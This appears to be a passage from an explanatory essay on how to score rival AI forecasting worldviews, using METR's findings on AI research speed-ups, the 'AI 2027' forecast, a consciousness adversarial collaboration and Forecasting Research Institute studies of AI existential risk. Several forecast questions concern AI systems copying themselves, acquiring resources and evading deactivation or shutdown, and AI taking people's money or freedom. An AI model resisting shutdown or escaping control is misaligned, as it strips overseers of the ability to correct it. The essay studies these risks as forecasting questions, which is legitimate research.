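Tadepalli also points to Google's new Gemini models, which had caught up on benchmarks although DeepMind reported little speed-up from AI. If automated research were decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He admits that its rivals may have better unreleased models.

Each of these readings can be turned into a prediction. The predictions in this table are inferred from the arguments, and neither camp has published them as forecasts.

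| Finding | If AI is driving the speed-up | If other causes matter more |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind found no significant speed-up | DeepMind speeds up when its internal models reach the level of Anthropic's | DeepMind stays on trend even with better models |
| Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled | The pace keeps rising without unusual growth in experimental computing power | The pace drops when that growth returns to normal |
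| Google's new models have caught up | Companies with more automated research pull ahead again | Companies with little automation keep up |

Even if METR is right about the present, its report doesn't test every claim in "AI 2027". Tadepalli notes that many people with long timelines expect the bottleneck to come later, when an AI that is excellent at AI research has to become excellent at everything else. They may think it will lack data from other fields. Progress at Anthropic gives them no reason to change that view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck had yet appeared, but a bottleneck at that later stage wouldn't have appeared yet.

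#### Was the AI Futures Project's repair a good one?

The AI Futures Project also had to explain a failed prediction, since its August model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. Its response was quite good by Lakatos's standard, because it made predictions that go well beyond the result that prompted them and that events could soon prove wrong. In the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for an AI that could replace the best human researchers was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

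One loophole is that the forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and people could easily disagree afterwards about whether a particular delay was substantial.

The August failure might also have strengthened the worldview relative to a rival. If a normal-technology forecaster had given the same speed-up a 1% chance, a model that gave it 4% would have gained on that forecaster by a factor of 4, even though both probabilities were low.

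### An experiment on two theories of consciousness

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and commit to their predictions before anyone sees the data. Neuroscientists in the Cogitate Consortium did this with two theories of consciousness and reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Nature, 2025).

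According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect each other, and it arises mainly towards the back of the brain. In global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a brain-wide network broadcasts information about it. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is an important part of that network.

Researchers who favoured neither theory ran the experiment. They showed faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols to 256 people for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded the participants' brain activity with scanners or, in some epilepsy patients, implanted electrodes.

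| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what the person sees? | At the back; the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too | In both, but the prefrontal cortex revealed only some features |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture stays | A burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | Lasting activity at the back; generally no second burst at the front |
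| Which areas act in synchrony? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture stays | The front and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between front and visual areas |

Each theory made some correct predictions but failed on one that its supporters had agreed was important. Neither side gave up its theory. Defenders stressed the results that suited them and questioned the auxiliary assumptions behind the others. They suggested that the electrodes might have covered too little of the back of the brain to detect the synchrony, or that people might not have been paying attention when a picture vanished, because their task didn't depend on it.

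The written predictions made it easier to judge such excuses. The consortium accepted that limited electrode coverage might explain the missing synchrony. It was much less convinced that the recordings were too insensitive to pick up the second burst, because they showed responses in visual areas when pictures vanished and strong prefrontal responses when pictures appeared.

The experiment also started a new argument about what the theories imply. After early results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because the predictions had little logical connection to the theory's central ideas. AI researchers should expect the same argument. If "AI 2027" does badly on a question about hospital adoption, its defenders can fairly say that hospitals were never central to its theory, so researchers should establish what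 is central before the contest.

The Cogitate predictions were also mostly all-or-nothing. If each side had given probabilities, readers could have calculated how much the mixed results favoured one theory over the other.

### Writing the excuses down first

Forecasters could register their auxiliary assumptions with each forecast and give each assumption a probability. Someone might give a 60% chance that Anthropic's pace will stay at least double its old rate through 2027, and an 80% chance that computing power for experiments will stay within a quarter of its trend. If computing power collapses, the forecaster has a legitimate excuse for a missed forecast. If computing power doubles and the pace holds up, the forecast comes true, but the pace can't all be attributed to the research loop.

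A long list of assumptions could give forecasters many ways to excuse a failed prediction. If someone names ten independent assumptions at 90% each, there is only a 35% chance that all of them hold. Organisers should therefore also require and score one overall probability with no conditions attached. A forecaster who expects many assumptions to fail then can't make a bold overall forecast without risking a poor score.

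Nobody can list every assumption, and forecasters learn new things between rounds. In its April 2026 update, AI Futures Project reduced the length of task that an AI must handle before it can fully automate coding from three years to one. If task lengths double every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. In August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to predict the milestone from how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knew which task length was right. Both changes are sensible, and the team published them with dates and reasons. They should affect the next forecast but not the score of the last one.

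Each camp could also say beforehand what would count as failure. Narayanan and Kapoor have done this broadly by conceding that strong AGI within a decade would defeat their view, but that could take until 2035 to resolve. A camp could instead agree to give up a specific claim, such as that people will always limit the pace of AI research, if it finishes 20 to 1 behind on the questions about that claim. The Cogitate results suggest that people may still refuse to give it up, but everyone else could see that they had broken their own rule.

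The remaining remedy is to treat every repaired version of a worldview as a new entry. Lifland and Kokotajlo did something like this when they graded their scenario. They first estimated that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace. After more data came in, they left that estimate in place and added a dated note saying the figure was closer to 75%.

A new entry shouldn't erase the old entry's record, though. Here is an invented example, in which the original version does badly and its supporters then repair it:

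| Version | Probability it gave to what happened | Rival's probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 20% | 5 to 1 against |
| Repaired | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 in favour |
| Both together | | | 2.5 to 1 against |

The repaired version may be a reasonable choice for next year's forecasts, but anyone judging the worldview should use the bottom row, since the same people drew both forecasts from the same central claim. Supporters who make several repairs should also have to name one official entry, as the COVID-19 hub's teams did.

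If the supporters instead repair the original by moving the explosion to 2035 and copying the rival's forecasts until then, every new likelihood ratio is 1, so the worldview stays 5 to 1 behind for as long as they copy those forecasts.

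## Does a good near-term record show who is right about catastrophe?

Even if nobody explains away failed predictions, a worldview with a clearly better five-year record on benchmarks, revenue and research speed could still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration to see how much people could learn about that question from the next few years.

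*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes two groups of 11 people. The "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Nine of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years.

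The median concerned participant initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Some of that small change was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI.

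Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that group would have.

### What is an answer worth?

Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and developed four questions designed to take about an hour each.

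For every question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe after a "no", because a person's current probability of catastrophe should equal the average of their probabilities after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely each answer is.

Value of information measures how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their belief. In an example from the study, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and she gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. She therefore expects a 35% chance of moving 8 points and a 65% chance of moving 4.3 points, which averages to about 5.6 points.

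The study's own measure is based on the logarithmic score. If *C* is the near-term event and *U* is the catastrophe, it works out as

value of information = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* if *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U* if not *C*), P(*U*))

where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). *D* is the improvement in score that Alice would expect from replacing her old belief *p* with her new belief *q*. Her question is worth 0.015 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.72 bits, so the question provides about 2% of the most she could learn. That was typical of the concerned group's highly ranked questions.

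Value of discrimination compares two people. It measures how much closer together their beliefs should be, on average, once a question has an answer. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The question that most often came out best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the real world. These are the forecasts of the median pair, under the aliases the study gave them:

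| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would drive Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A "no" would bring them closer. The study weights these outcomes by a compromise between their two forecasts, a 22% chance of "yes". The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, only 1 point narrower than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which it shrinks by 5.35%.)

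Even that one point depends on whose forecast you use. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. She can't expect to become less worried on average, because if she did, she should be less worried already. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks by 1.8 points. As long as Yael remains more worried than Blake, you can expect a question to narrow their gap only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is. CSET's workshop found that such questions are scarce.

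The sceptics' low estimates also limit how likely they can consider a large increase in those estimates. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can think there is at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise that estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 20%.

These figures describe one question at a time. Ten unrelated questions that each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement would together remove about 40%. The real questions overlap, though, and nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprises at once.

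### Whose change of mind would count?

Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would give AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance. The concerned group wanted to know whether three of five named alignment researchers, who work on giving AI the right goals, would say they had halved their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The median sceptic wouldn't react to the alignment researchers' answers, so that question would probably widen the gap between the groups.

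Several popular topics turned out to be nearly useless. The median participant in both groups would learn nothing about catastrophe from whether US economic growth averaged 4% a year. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10%. AI has since proved famous conjectures, so the sceptics are presumably ahead by 2 to 1 on that question. But the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", and the median sceptic put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. The sceptics' better forecast on mathematics is therefore almost no evidence that they are right about catastrophe.

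People may also be bad at predicting how they would react. One question was about two AI incidents by 2030 that kill large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant gave a 37% chance of catastrophe if this happened. After about an hour on a fuller version, the median was 17%, which was lower than the median if the incidents didn't happen, presumably because a disaster might make people act. Individual answers to the fuller version ranged from 6% to 90%.

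### Can interviews produce better questions?

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find more informative questions. A conditional tree is a branching set of events in which each event's probability depends on earlier ones. The interviewers asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100.

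The team wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters made conditional forecasts on them. The team compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than every popular question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview-based questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

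But even nine times as much information is still only a small amount. The best interview question for 2030 was whether AI systems would take away many people's money, votes or freedom, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. It provided 3.55% of the maximum information, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, provided 1.68%, which is encouraging because anyone can follow revenue from year to year.

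The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users often choose questions because they care about the answers, whether or not those answers bear on extinction. All eight raters were fairly sceptical about AI risk, and they tended to value questions about concrete harm. The experts were more interested in advanced capabilities and in whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. A contest would need questions that both groups find informative.

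### Did the better forecasters expect less risk?

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. If the more accurate forecasters had mostly been on one side, that would have been some reason to trust that side.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then plotted each group's median estimates of several risks by 2100. The more accurate groups didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

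This is a good reason not to use the tournament's scores to dismiss either side, but it's only weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant. Few questions had resolved, and the groups differed little in accuracy, so luck could easily have hidden a real relationship. If skill had a correlation of 0.4 with low estimates of risk, but only a tenth of the variation in scores came from skill, the observed correlation would be about 0.4 × √0.1, or 0.13. With 169 participants, it would need to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant.

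The scores also rate individual forecasters, not worldviews, and someone could score well by forecasting hydrogen prices sensibly without having any theory of AI. Researchers can so far compare short-run accuracy only with long-run opinions, because nobody knows yet whose long-run opinions are accurate.

A commenter on the institute's summary of the 2023 project argued that if a long, complicated argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it's probably not good enough. That seems a fair reason for the concerned group to doubt itself. But superforecasters earned their reputation on much shorter-term questions. In one large competition, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, and in 2023 the year 2100 was about 130 times as far away as that. Another commenter thought that people who predict something unprecedented have little choice but to use long arguments,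 since they can't appeal to history.

### Scoring the chain link by link

A worldview's account of catastrophe has several steps, and graders can score the early ones separately. The 2023 forecasts give a rough idea of where the two groups part. Both expected that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. They also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years. Dividing each group's median for one step by its median for the step before gives this chain:

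| Step, by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned divided by sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work | 88% | 90% | 1 |
| If so, AI kills more than 60% of people | 36% | 1.1% | 33 |
| If so, the result is an existential catastrophe | 63% | 12% | 5 |
| All three steps | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

Dividing the medians gives only a rough estimate, because they can come from different people and AI might kill billions without first exceeding people in nearly all cognitive work. But the groups give very similar forecasts of whether AI will reach that level, so those forecasts can't settle much of their disagreement, which is nearly all about what happens afterwards.

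Part of the disagreement is about timing. Participants also forecast a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and average wellbeing below 4 out of 10.

| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years the totals are 40% and 30%, which is close for people who disagree so much about this century. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Evidence about pace could therefore matter more to this dispute than it would seem from the METR question alone. But nobody can check a forecast for the year 3000, and some of the agreement comes from the wider definition.

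To score the middle of the chain, graders need questions about whether AI systems do serious harm and whether people respond in time. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, includes some. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. That implies roughly 16% and 18% by 2031, so this question would hardly distinguish the two groups, though it might distinguish worldviews.

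The survey also asked when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and both groups gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Sceptics in the 2023 project expected society to react well to early signs of danger, so prompt action after an accident would support them. The concerned group would gain support if governments ignored a series of accidents. Such questions need careful wording, because this one covered only initial releases. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

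Breaking catastrophe into steps can favour one side. Sceptics tended to argue that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants argued that many things must go right for it to survive. Five independent steps with a 60% chance each have an 8% chance of all happening, so whichever outcome is said to need a long list of steps will look unlikely. Each camp should therefore set out its own steps, and graders should score those steps individually without treating either camp's combined probability as neutral.

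A worldview that correctly predicts the early steps toward catastrophe may still be wrong about the last one. Inferring the last step from the early ones resembles using an emergent constraint in climate science, where observations of the current climate help narrow projections of future change, but here no shared physics justifies the connection.

### What could 2030 settle?

Most of the 2023 project's questions resolve in 2030, and so does the tournament's next large batch. They will test forecasts made seven or eight years ahead, while most research on forecasting covers periods of two years or less. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over that longer period hold different views about existential risk.

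Some of these questions could provide strong evidence for one side but only weak evidence for the other. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of a "yes" on the METR question, and the median sceptic gave 1%. A "yes" would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, but a "no" would favour the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1.

Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far success in 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100. Bayes' rule limits how far the evidence should move a forecast. Someone who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right should put catastrophe at about 10%, the average of the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%. That falls to about 1.1% if the evidence then favours the sceptics by 20 to 1, or rises to about 19% if it favours the concerned group by the same ratio.

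Those shifts are justified only if the evidence bears on the whole chain. If it came only from questions about capabilities, someone could accept the winner's view of capabilities without changing their estimates for the later steps. Even if the concerned group lost by 20 to 1, its view would still keep the estimate at about nine times the sceptics' own.

### Acting on a score for pace

Governments have to make decisions about AI long before anyone can know whether it will cause extinction, and a worldview's record of forecasting the pace of AI progress can help with those decisions. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it's rapid. If a government raises its probability of rapid progress from 20% to 80% because the worldview that predicts it keeps forecasting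 well, then on the experts' figures its estimate of the risk should rise from 3.6% to 8.4%.

The link between pace and danger is disputed. In the 2023 project, ten participants thought that world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four expected no difference. Some reasoned that people could get that much growth from AI only if they had learned to control it.

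The case for preparing sooner is stronger than the case for any particular estimate of the danger. Optimists and pessimists in the 2026 survey agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Many of the 2023 sceptics were counting on people to respond in time, so rapid progress should worry them too.
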